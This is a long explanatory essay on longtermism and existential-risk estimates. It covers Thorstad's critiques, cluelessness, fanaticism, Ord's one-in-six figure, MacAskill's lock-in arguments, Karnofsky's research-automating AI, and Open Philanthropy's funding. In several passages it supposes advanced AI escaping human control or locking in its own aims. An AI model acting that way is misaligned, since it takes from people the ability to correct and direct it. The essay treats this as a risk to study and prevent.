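With ten billion people in each century, a tenth of a century still equals a billion lives. Saving that many with bed nets, at $4,000 per life, would cost $4 trillion. The result removes the astronomical numbers but leaves a good case for spending on safety, provided that someone knows how to achieve such a cut in risk.

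Defenders can restore the astronomical numbers if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by permanently low risk. If the danger ends with this century and the risk is *q* in each later one, surviving is worth *v* ÷ *q*, where *v* is the value of one century. Cutting this century's risk *r* by a fraction *f* then gains *f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *q*. With a present risk of 20%, a later risk of 0.01% and a cut of one tenth, the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000, or the value of 200 centuries. The gain shrinks quickly if the danger lasts beyond this century.

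| How long the risk stays at 20% a century before falling to 0.01% | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|
| This century only | 200 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 27 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 3 centuries |
| 50 centuries | about 0.1 centuries |
| Forever | 0.1 centuries |

Advocates who rely on the astronomical numbers must therefore believe that risk is substantial now, will soon fall enormously and will then stay low. Thorstad doubted that anyone had given good enough reasons to believe this. Some people expect settlements on other planets to protect humanity, which is plausible for asteroids but much less so for a hostile superintelligence. Others expect richer societies to spend more on safety. "Existential Risk and Growth", by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, models this possibility. But risk in the example falls from 20% to 0.01%, a factor of 2,000,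 and some later technology could raise it again. A separate dispute arose over whether this century is unusually dangerous or influential.

The model assumes that every century has equal value, but a civilisation that grew or spread through space would have more to lose. It also assumes that our efforts affect the risk in only one century, but a lasting treaty or a safe design for advanced AI might reduce risk in many.

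### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

In "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk", published in *Ethics* in 2024, Thorstad applied similar reasoning to calculations that longtermists often cite. He identified three mistakes:

- treating a cut in the risk during one period as a cut in the total risk over humanity's whole future
- ignoring background risk, which is the chance that something else ends humanity later
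- assuming that population will rise to the most that the environment can support.

Bostrom's 2013 calculation shows how much the first mistake matters. He multiplied the 10¹⁶ lives of a billion-year future by a risk reduction of 10⁻⁸. This is right only if the action raises the chance of surviving all ten million centuries by 10⁻⁸, which means the chance must end up at least 10⁻⁸. The average risk per century can then be no more than about two in a million. Few people who worry about existential risk believe the risk is that low.

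Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic calculation shows the effect of background risk. They took the chance of an extinction-level pandemic this century as one in 22,000, and assumed that $250 billion would remove 1% of it. The absolute reduction is one in 2.2 million, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each $100. On the restricted estimate, that gives

1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 0.018 lives,

which they round to 0.02, nearly as good as bed nets. But 10¹⁴ people need 10,000 more centuries of ten billion people each. If total existential risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect only 1 ÷ 0.2, or five, centuries after escaping the pandemic, counting this one. That is 5 × 10¹⁰ people, and the result becomes

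1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 5 × 10¹⁰ = 0.000009 lives per $100.

Bed nets are now almost 3,000 times better, and about 140 times better even at a risk of 1% a century. Greaves and MacAskill deliberately assumed a high cost for a broad programme of health spending, so a cheaper, more focused project would reduce the gap. But it would have to be thousands of times more cost-effective to close the gap at the higher level of risk.

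The mistake about population could be just as large. Women in many countries now have fewer than two children on average. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, all later generations combined would have only three times as many people as the present one. No one can be sure that such a decline would continue for centuries, and longtermists can give some weight to recovery or space settlement, but their conclusion would then depend again on the scenarios that the restricted estimate left out.

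### Not knowing whether we help or harm

Thorstad and Tarsney both asked how large our effects on the far future are. We may also not know whether those effects are good or bad overall, a problem called cluelessness.

Even a shopping trip can alter the distant future. It delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive a child, and so changes who is born and what they later do. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that such effects make it hopeless to judge actions by all their consequences. Greaves answered in a 2016 paper that in such trivial cases, whichever choice we make, we have no more reason to expect unusually good people to be born than unusually bad ones. She concluded that the unknown effects cancel in expectation, so we can base our decision on the effects we foresee.

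Larger decisions are harder because there are specific reasons for and against them. Saving children from malaria may change the size of the population, which could help or harm economic growth, politics and the climate. AI safety research may prevent a catastrophe, but it may also speed up the arrival of dangerous AI systems by making AI more useful and attracting investment. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think that success is no more likely than making things worse.

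This is a reasonable answer for someone willing to settle on one best estimate. Some philosophers think the evidence is often too poor for that, and that we should use a range of probabilities instead. Suppose that spending $1 billion on AI safety would prevent 2% of AI catastrophes but might also cause some, and that reasonable estimates of the number caused range from half to twice the number prevented. The spending then does net good on some estimates and net harm on others. Under one common rule, an option is better than another only if it is better on every reasonable estimate, so AI safety is neither better nor worse than bed nets. Andreas Mogensen, also at the institute, argued in "Maximal Cluelessness" that such a rule conflicts with many of effective altruism's rankings of causes. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range is wide enough to undermine their argument, but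 say they are less certain of this than of their single estimate.

They also consider people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. Such people could not have known how much science would matter, and might have tried to spread Christianity by force. We may be missing something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill propose including a category for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" in the calculation. This keeps the calculation mathematically consistent but gives no guidance on what value to assign to the category, so a medieval reformer could have included it and still tried to spread Christianity by force.

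People also tend to avoid bets whose odds they don't know, which may seem to favour bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an altruist should worry about uncertainty in how the world will go, not in how much difference they make. Suppose an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you already stand to win $100 if the next ball drawn is red. A second bet that pays $100 if that ball is black also has unknown odds, but taking it guarantees that you win $100. Similarly, spending on pandemic preparedness may have an uncertain effect without making humanity's prospects any more uncertain.

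### Tiny probabilities and enormous rewards

Greaves and MacAskill also face the problem of fanaticism that had troubled Beckstead. Their example is a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but it would almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people would die.

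The main defence of fanaticism is that every alternative also has unattractive results. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas imagined a sequence of gambles that begins with saving 1,000 lives for certain. Each step multiplies the prize by ten but lowers the chance of winning by 1% of its previous level. Every step looks like an improvement, but after 1,000 steps the chance of winning is about one in 23,000, and with more steps it gets arbitrarily close to zero. Someone who prefers the certain 1,000 lives to the final gamble must refuse a step somewhere, and so must think that even a vastly greater prize cannot make up for a slightly lower chance at that point. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Hayden Wilkinson, also at the institute, defended fanaticism openly, partly because some alternatives imply that what we should do today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt.

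Greaves and MacAskill tentatively concluded that fanaticism does not defeat their argument. They pointed out that wearing a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride guards against a risk of death of about one in a million, and nobody considers that fanatical. Spending $1 billion on their AI programme would have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is ten times higher. A donor who gives $10,000 pays for a hundred-thousandth of the programme, which gives a one in ten billion chance of preventing it. They accepted that this chance may be too small for an individual to act on if the worry about fanaticism is right.

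The comparison includes only the one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe this century and leaves out the other small probabilities in the calculation. A one-in-a-trillion chance of humanity filling the Milky Way would be enough to produce the main estimate of the number of future people. The AI project still comes out ahead on the restricted estimate, which doesn't depend on any such chance, so their defence works best for readers who accept the AI figures and believe that humanity could last a million years.

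Tarsney later offered a compromise in "Expected Value, to a Point", published in *Noûs* in 2025. Everyone is very uncertain about how much value the universe contains independently of their own choices. He showed that, given enough of this background uncertainty, a very weak principle requires us to choose the option with the highest expected value in most ordinary decisions. The principle is that we should prefer an option if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. It does not require us to maximise expected value when an option's whole advantage comes from tiny chances of extreme outcomes. This gives a principled reason to treat a road-safety programme differently from Pascal's mugger. Whether the principle requires us to favour a donation to reduce existential risk depends on the donation's probability of success and on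 how great the background uncertainty is.

### Agreement and dispute in *Essays on Longtermism*

*Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), is a 608-page open-access collection by supporters and critics of longtermism. Greaves had written the main defence of strong longtermism, and Thorstad some of the main objections. After the editors' introduction, 30 chapters discuss whether longtermism is true, whether anyone can predict the far future, what to prioritise, and how institutions might change. Several contributors summarised their chapters on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Summary thread* (Tremlett, 2025).

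Contributors who want to help the far future disagree about how to do it. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question the special priority that many longtermists give to preventing extinction. They compare the share of future lives that would be lost in a disaster with the share of living people it would kill. For extinction, both are 100%. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population never recovers, about 10% of future lives are lost too, so the ratio is the same. Reducing a 1% risk of extinction would then be no more valuable than reducing a 10% risk of the smaller disaster by the same proportion. Extinction deserves special priority only if the population would at least partly recover from a smaller disaster. (Alexandrie's online summary reverses the effect of recovery on the ratio, but its conclusion is right.)

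Parfit had assumed such a recovery when he compared a war that kills 99% of people with extinction. Alexandrie and Eden tested this assumption against three standard population models. When a disaster kills people but leaves land and machines intact, only the Malthusian model clearly predicts recovery. None of the three does if the disaster destroys people, machines and natural resources in equal proportion. That last condition is hard to meet, because most of the world's farmland and minerals would survive a pandemic or a war.

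Toby Ord's chapter compares ways of changing humanity's whole future. He finds that bringing every later achievement forward by a year cannot easily match the value of reducing existential risk, because the benefit of the speed-up does not grow with the length of the future. If speeding up progress also brings humanity's end forward, it does harm. Heather Browning and Walter Veit object that longtermists have considered almost only humans. Animals already vastly outnumber people, and many of them suffer, so the long-term future could be worse than longtermists usually estimate.

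In a chapter written in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Shakked and Ilan Noy explain why the institute found it harder to influence economics. They argue that leading journals reward precise estimates of cause and effect or difficult mathematical theory, whereas research on the far future has to combine forecasts, history and informed judgement. Shakked Noy added in 2025 that economists were publishing far more about AI, but that most of this work was still the kind that leading journals reward.

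Agreement is easier to find on what governments should do now. The cost-benefit test that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply in their chapter counts only living citizens. To illustrate, suppose that a programme reduces the chance that every American dies in the next decade by one in 10,000. With 330 million people, that saves 33,000 lives in expectation. American agencies value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million, so the programme is worth up to

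33,000 × $10 million = $330 billion.

Shulman and Thornley believe that a policy based on this test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. That is plausible if a few fairly cheap measures can remove most of the risk, but much less so if the cost of reducing it keeps climbing. Applying the test also requires an estimate of how much a programme would reduce the risk, and for AI that estimate is as uncertain as it was in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation. Spending based on the test would also be too low for the world as a whole, because each government would count only the benefit to its own citizens, and the United States has about 4% of the world's people.

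## Books and essays for general readers, 2020 to 2022

Toby Ord published *The Precipice* in March 2020, Holden Karnofsky published the blog series "The Most Important Century" in 2021, and William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. All three wrote for a general audience and believed that people now alive have an unusual chance to affect the whole human future. MacAskill had also written the best-known argument for doubting that people today have a greater chance to do so than people at any other time.

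### Ord's reasons for protecting humanity

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) calls the present period "the Precipice" and says he thinks it began when people first became able to destroy themselves. He agrees with Carl Sagan that humanity has grown powerful without growing equally wise. The period can't last long, because at Ord's estimated risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. He hopes that humanity will bring the risk down and keep it down, a condition he calls existential security. David Thorstad later questioned whether anyone has good reason to expect the risk to fall in this way.

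In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that people in the field had often made their case in a "mathsy" way, multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers of lives. He thought this unnecessary, because almost anyone can see that it would be bad to lose every cultural tradition and everything people might still achieve.

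His chapter on ethics therefore offers several reasons, most of which do not rely on the total view. An existential catastrophe would probably kill or ruin billions of people now alive. It would also prevent everything that later generations might have enjoyed or achieved, which was Parfit's reason. Ord also draws on the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. We cannot give anything back to the thousands of generations whose knowledge and institutions we inherited, but we can pass on what they gave us. If humanity died out, it could also never make up for its past wrongs.

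Ord also treats humanity as a single agent with virtues and vices, and thinks that risking its whole future for short-term gains would show very little prudence or patience. Finally, he says that we may be the only intelligent life in the universe, in which case our extinction would leave nobody able to understand the universe or to act for moral reasons.

Someone who rejects the total view can accept most of this. But the appeals to the past and to character do not become stronger as the future gets longer. We would owe our ancestors the same whether humanity could last another thousand years or another billion. These appeals give us reason to treat existential risk as an important problem, but not as more important than everything else.

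### What the fossil record shows

To find out how much of the danger comes from nature, a researcher could add up the known hazards, but this would leave out any that nobody has discovered. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used humanity's survival as evidence instead. Homo sapiens has existed for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each of them, the chance of surviving them all would have been

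0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002,

or about two in a billion. The true risk must be much lower.

If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant *r*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is *e*⁻ʳᵗ. At a yearly risk of one in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took this as a very safe upper limit. At one in 87,000, the chance would have been 10%, so the risk is probably lower than that. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, so the same 10% test gives it a limit of one in 870,000 per year, or one in 8,700 per century. In his book, Ord put the total natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century.

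Bostrom's work on observation selection effects suggests an objection. Only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can study its own record, so perhaps every such species would find a long one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answered with a model in which the time science takes to develop depends partly on luck. If species typically die out after 1,000 years and science normally takes a million years to develop, the few species that develop it in time will do so unusually early and have a record of only about 1,000 years. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence that the risk is low, and in the simplest model, correcting for the selection effect changes the limits on that risk by less than a factor of two. The reasoning fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this implausible.

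The limit covers only extinction, and only hazards that our ancestors also faced. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports Seth Baum's caution that it does not account for how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. Foragers did not depend on power grids or imported grain, so although their survival is good evidence that an eruption would not kill everyone, it is poor evidence that civilisation would recover from one.

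### One in six

Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each main source over the next 100 years.

| Source | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
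| Other known risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| **All sources** | **1 in 6** |

If the risks are independent, they combine to about 18%, or roughly one in six. Unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with ours, accounts for more than half of the total.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that these were his own subjective estimates, which he had tried to keep separate from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book. One of those scientific figures, which ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins repeat, is the one in 120,000 chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the coming century. Nobody knows how likely such an impact is to end civilisation permanently, so Ord had to judge that for himself. He was also surprised to learn that no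 proposed method of deflection would work on an asteroid large enough to threaten extinction. A ten-kilometre asteroid has a thousand times the mass of a one-kilometre asteroid. The lack of a workable method is a serious problem for Matheny's calculation, which assumed that a $20 billion system could halve the risk.

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the risk from AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. His estimate for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones. Evolution favours viruses that spread, and killing the host often does not help them do so, whereas a military programme or an apocalyptic cult may want to kill as many people as possible. According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,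 Ord starts with an initial impression of a risk's size rather than treating the risk as negligible until science proves otherwise. That is sensible for a technology with no track record, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on the initial impression.

Ord's one-in-six estimate was based on the assumption that people will respond to the danger. If they mostly continued to ignore it, he thought the risk would be about one in three. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove.

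The table includes only direct causes. Ord estimated that war between great powers effectively adds more than a percentage point of existential risk, ten times his figure for nuclear war. His reason was that such a war could also speed up work on other weapons and make cooperation harder. This view is closer to that of the Cambridge researchers who wanted to study how dangers interact.

### Objections to the numbers, and Ord's update

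Politicians soon began to cite the book. Ord reports that a British prime minister quoted it in a speech to the United Nations, and the Australian politician Andrew Leigh cited the one-in-six figure in a speech in Melbourne. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), the statistician Steven Stern called the figure "quite a specific number, and an alarming one". The figure measures how confident Ord is and cannot be a frequency, since humanity will live through this century only once.

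ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write that Ord's estimates involve some guesswork, and that Thorstad considers those for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. They note that the total is close to the 19% chance of extinction in the Oxford conference survey of 2008. This is only weak support for Ord's total, because he worked at the institute that ran the survey. In a larger and more independent survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more.

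Ord asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude of each figure, and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Even that margin seems too narrow for AI, where it gives a range of about 3% to 30%. Many AI researchers think a catastrophe highly unlikely, while Yudkowsky thinks it almost certain.

*Critical Review of The Precipice*, another forum post, warns that exaggerating such risks makes people who try to raise awareness of them less credible. Ord gives the same warning in the book. But he thought it would be almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" throughout a book without saying whether he meant one in a million or one in ten. His estimates at least let critics say which of his judgements they reject.

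In a talk in February 2024, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were no longer heading for the worst scenario. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He pointed out that people had lowered the risk from emissions by their actions, whereas scientists had discovered that the risk from the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide was never as high as it had seemed.

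The risk from nuclear war had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field.

Ord found the evidence on pandemics mixed. Scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was about ten years. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI was making it easier to learn how to engineer a virus. He was somewhat reassured that language models learn a great deal about human values from text and do not have to pursue goals of their own. He expected people to build goal-pursuing agents out of them anyway, and companies have since done so. He welcomed governments' new interest in AI safety but was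 very worried by the race between the largest technology companies.

Ord gave no new probabilities, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far. Figures this coarse can help people rank the dangers, but they are of little use for measuring progress from year to year.

### MacAskill's test, and the abolition of slavery

Ord wrote mostly about how humanity might lose its future. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives more attention to how people might change its character, and he proposes a test for the long-term value of an event. Significance is how much value a state of affairs adds per year, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is the share of that time that would not have happened without the event. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022), the value of the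 event is the product of the three:

value = significance × persistence × contingency.

Significance here means the average value of the *extra* time. Suppose a state of affairs lasts four periods and adds 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in them. Without the event, it would have existed only in the middle two, so the first and last periods are extra. Persistence is four periods, contingency is one half, and significance is (1 + 8) ÷ 2, or 4.5. The product of the three is 9, the total value of the two extra periods.

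MacAskill's main historical case is the abolition of slavery. Wyman-McCarthy (2023) writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade considered it an unalterable fact. In the late 1780s, a small group in London started a campaign against it that spread within a few years. MacAskill gives much of the credit to earlier Quakers such as Benjamin Lay, who publicly denounced slave owners in his own Pennsylvania community. MacAskill argues that economic forces did not make abolition inevitable, because slavery was still profitable and Parliament had to pay slave owners £20 million in compensation.

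Abolition was plainly significant, and its effects may last as long as civilisation does. It is much harder to show that abolition was contingent. Michael Plant, a philosopher at Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, reviewed the book for the journal *Utilitas*. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, observes that many people had similar ideas at about the same time in other campaigns for rights. He finds it hard to believe that slavery would never have ended. As a generous estimate, he supposes that the early abolitionists brought its end forward by 300 years.

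The test shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a world without slavery lasts a million years and is worth one unit more in each year. On Plant's assumption, contingency is 300 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.03%, and the abolitionists' achievement is worth 300 units. But if there was a 10% chance that slavery would otherwise have lasted the whole million years, the expected gain is

0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 300 = 100,270 units,

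more than 300 times as much. MacAskill therefore doesn't need to show that slavery would probably have lasted, only that there was a real chance of it. The history he cites is good evidence that abolition could have come later, but much weaker evidence that it might never have come.

Another objection is that MacAskill credits the wrong people with ending slavery. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* complains that he singles out Benjamin Lay but never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the slave revolt in Haiti, or Abraham Lincoln. He attributes abolition to moral change rather than to revolution, war or payments to slave owners. Abolition would still be contingent if the objection is right, because revolts and wars can also succeed or fail. But the objection casts doubt on the lesson abolition offers today's longtermists, who mostly hope to change the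 future by argument.

### Lock-in, collapse and stagnation

MacAskill compares civilisation to molten glass, which people can shape only until it sets. His historical example is China, where many schools of thought competed until the Han dynasty made Confucianism the official doctrine. Confucianism remained influential for some 2,000 years. He fears that advanced AI could let whoever controls it keep their values in place for far longer.

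He would prefer a world that keeps many cultures and moral ideas alive and lets people move between them, so that better ideas can win over time. He acknowledges that preventing anyone from locking in their values might require making some rules permanent, such as rules that protect free debate, and that this would be a limited kind of lock-in.

MacAskill is fairly optimistic about recovery from a collapse. If a catastrophe killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million people would survive, with libraries, tools and domesticated crops to help them rebuild. He worries that they might lack easily reached coal, and gives this as an unusual reason to leave coal in the ground. Parfit's argument that extinction would be much worse than a war killing 99% of people assumes that the survivors would recover. If MacAskill is right that recovery is very likely, that assumption holds.

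MacAskill treats stagnation as a serious threat. As population growth slows and new ideas become harder to find, technology might stop advancing when people can already make terrible weapons but cannot yet defend against them. If, for illustration, this left a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the risk over 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Further technological progress would be safer than stagnation if the new inventions protected people better than the earlier ones did.

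### Why survival and values are separate aims

City Journal's review describes MacAskill as recommending two kinds of important work: helping to secure humanity's survival and improving the values that guide the future. In a summary of *What We Owe the Future* for the Next Big Idea Club, he calls bad moral views "at least as scary" as the threat from engineered pandemics.

Ensuring humanity's survival and improving the quality of its future are separate aims, because humanity could survive with terrible values or die out with good ones. As Beckstead had argued, a lasting improvement in the quality of the future can be as valuable as reducing extinction risk. If survival is already very likely, there is little risk left to remove, but a poor future could still be made much better.

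Survival is worth securing only if the future is likely to be good, and MacAskill tentatively argues that it is. He reasons that people often create good things for their own sake but seldom create suffering for its own sake, so the best futures seem more likely than the worst.

### Plant's other objections

Plant writes that usually glowing reviews and profiles seemed to appear in every outlet he had heard of, and that MacAskill went on an American late-night talk show. A few months later, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had close links to the movement, damaged MacAskill's reputation. Plant's review does not mention FTX. He enjoyed the book but thought it hid how controversial its premises are.

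He first objects to the argument's logic. Philosophers matter, he argues, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, but it does not follow that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. He is right that the three premises are not enough. The argument also needs the claim that future people are so numerous, and so neglected, that helping them does more good than most alternatives. Greaves and MacAskill had tried to support this claim elsewhere with estimates of cost-effectiveness.

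Plant also objects to comparing distance in time with distance in space, because most people of the far future are hypothetical. Many philosophers share Narveson's neutrality about creating happy people, and Plant argues that longtermism faces a severe challenge if they are right.

MacAskill answers that neutrality would make preventing extinction much less important but would leave strong reasons to improve the future if humanity survives. Slowing climate change, designing better institutions and making AI safe would still matter. This answer works for people who hold the looser person-affecting view, but it does not address Plant's further point that the Non-Identity Problem undermines the premise that we can make future people's lives go better.

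MacAskill rejects neutrality. He thinks a new life makes the world better if its wellbeing is above a low positive level, a view very close to the total view. The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and MacAskill and 28 other philosophers signed a statement that this alone is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant worries that general readers will take the statement to mean that philosophers have settled the matter, when many still reject the total view.

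Finally, Plant doubts that the book amounts to a moral revolution, since people already have reasons to prevent wars and pandemics. MacAskill admits that someone in 1500 could hardly have known how to help us, so he recommends work that looks useful in many futures. The more he relies on such work, the less his advice differs from what others already want. Longtermism could still change how much society spends on this work, but Plant is right that MacAskill does not say by how much.

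### Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"

MacAskill argues that civilisation will soon become fixed, partly because of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped to lead Open Philanthropy, made AI the centre of his case in essays on his blog, *Cold Takes*.

Karnofsky begins by arguing that the present is already strange. The world economy has recently grown by a few per cent a year, and readers tend to think of this as normal. At 2% a year, after 8,200 years the economy would be

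1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Growth must therefore slow down at some point, and the current period will turn out to be a brief exception in human history. This does not show that the next century will be more eventful than the last, since growth might simply fade.

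Karnofsky then explains why growth might speed up first. For most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI could do everything that human scientists do to advance technology. He calls this system PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". Companies could copy it as fast as they could build computers. The copies would invent better computers and better AI, and the loop would start again. Centuries of progress might then happen within years or decades.

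He drew on several forecasts, including a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that compared the computing power needed to train such systems with estimates based on the human brain. In 2021 he put the chance of AI this transformative at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

The last step of the argument links fast progress to lasting influence. A civilisation with such technology might settle the galaxy and include digital people. Its rulers could control these people's environment and values and keep both stable. Decisions made around the time AI automates research could then shape everything that follows. If the AI's aims differed from ours, humans might have no part in those decisions.

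The conclusion holds only if every step does. Progress could stall, for example, because experiments take time or because some tasks still need people. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's two-thirds but gives even odds each to explosive progress and lasting effects gets 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in six. That is still a very high probability for a claim that this century may be the most important in history.

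### Are we living at the hinge of history?

MacAskill thought claims like Karnofsky's have a very low prior probability. Derek Parfit had written that we live during the "hinge of history". In a 2019 forum post, which became the chapter "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?" (2022), MacAskill argued that we probably do not. He measured a period's influence by how much good a longtermist could do by spending a given amount directly at that time.

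In simplified form, his first argument starts from the assumption that humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries. Before we look at any evidence, the chance that ours is the most influential century is one in 10,000. To raise that to about 50%, we would need evidence 10,000 times as likely to appear in the most influential century as in any other. Arguments about the far future are rarely so reliable. If equally persuasive arguments would wrongly convince people in just one century in a hundred, hearing them raises the probability only to about 1%.

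His second argument is that knowledge has grown over time. A longtermist in 1600 would have known so little about what matters, or how to achieve it, that saving money for later generations would have been wiser than spending it. If this pattern continues, later generations will be better placed than we are to act. Longtermists should then save more, do more research and build up the movement, whereas Karnofsky's view favours preparing for advanced AI now.

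In "The Hinge of History Hypothesis", published in the journal *Analysis*, Andreas Mogensen of the Global Priorities Institute replied that MacAskill's definition of influence is ambiguous, and criticised both arguments. The definition matters because the good that one more donation can do differs from the effect of everything people do in a period. For example, an extra donation might achieve very little in a decisive century if governments were already spending heavily on safety.

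The low starting probability is also open to doubt, because we already know that we live early in any million-year future, not in a century chosen at random. Early centuries have special influence because if humanity dies out or locks in its values, all later generations lose their chance to decide. Suppose that one of these events must happen within the next 100 centuries, and is equally likely to happen in each. The starting probability is then one in 100, and the evidence needed to reach even odds is about a hundred times weaker.

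Reasoning as though we were random members of the human race also leads to John Leslie's doomsday argument, that our early position is evidence for a shorter future. A shorter future contains fewer centuries, so it would be less surprising if ours were the most influential.

Plant uses the hinge paper against *What We Owe the Future*. He asks how MacAskill can doubt that we live at the hinge and still expect us to succeed in shaping the distant future, when nobody before us has clearly done so. But MacAskill argued only that this century is probably not the most influential. He accepted that it might be far more influential than most, because growth is unusually fast and humanity still lives on one planet. That would be enough to support the book's argument, and Ord's view that the dangerous period may last several centuries. Karnofsky makes a stronger claim in his title, although his practical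 advice, to prepare for AI that can automate research, depends mainly on how soon such AI arrives.

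## Who paid for the work, from Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky wrote about the most important century and also helped give away one of the largest fortunes in American philanthropy, that of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. James Martin's gift started the Future of Humanity Institute, but Moskovitz and Tuna have since paid for far more work on existential risk than any other donors.

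### A project inside GiveWell

Tuna and Moskovitz set up their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview from 2026, Tuna recalls that most people told the couple to follow their passions, advice she says did not help them much. They turned to GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded in 2007, instead of hiring their own staff. Together they looked for causes beyond the tested health charities GiveWell recommended, in a project that was first called GiveWell Labs and was renamed Open Philanthropy in 2014. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

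GiveWell lets Good Ventures and its advisers cover no more than 20% of its operating costs. Probably few organisations that work on existential risk could cover their costs under such a rule.

Good Ventures still has no staff. Open Philanthropy recommended grants, and Moskovitz and Tuna kept the final say over their money. At first, staff got approval by emailing Tuna. Staff later made many decisions on their own, but Open Philanthropy wrote in its review of 2023 that both donors had become more involved and that some of these decisions would now reflect their views.

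The staff choose causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, then look for the grants that do the most good per dollar. For health and welfare they have a numerical standard. They assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so it does 100 times as much good for someone on $500 a year as for someone on $50,000. After 2022, each dollar they spent had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to the person on $50,000, or 20 times as much as giving a dollar to the person on $500. This works out at roughly one extra year of healthy life for every $50.

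Nobody can confidently do a comparable calculation for a grant meant to reduce the risk of bioterrorism. Coefficient Giving (2025), formerly Open Philanthropy, says formal estimates are less useful in such cases, so its staff set intermediate goals and rank proposals against each other. The judgement of a few grantmakers therefore matters much more for existential risk than for malaria.

### How much they committed each year

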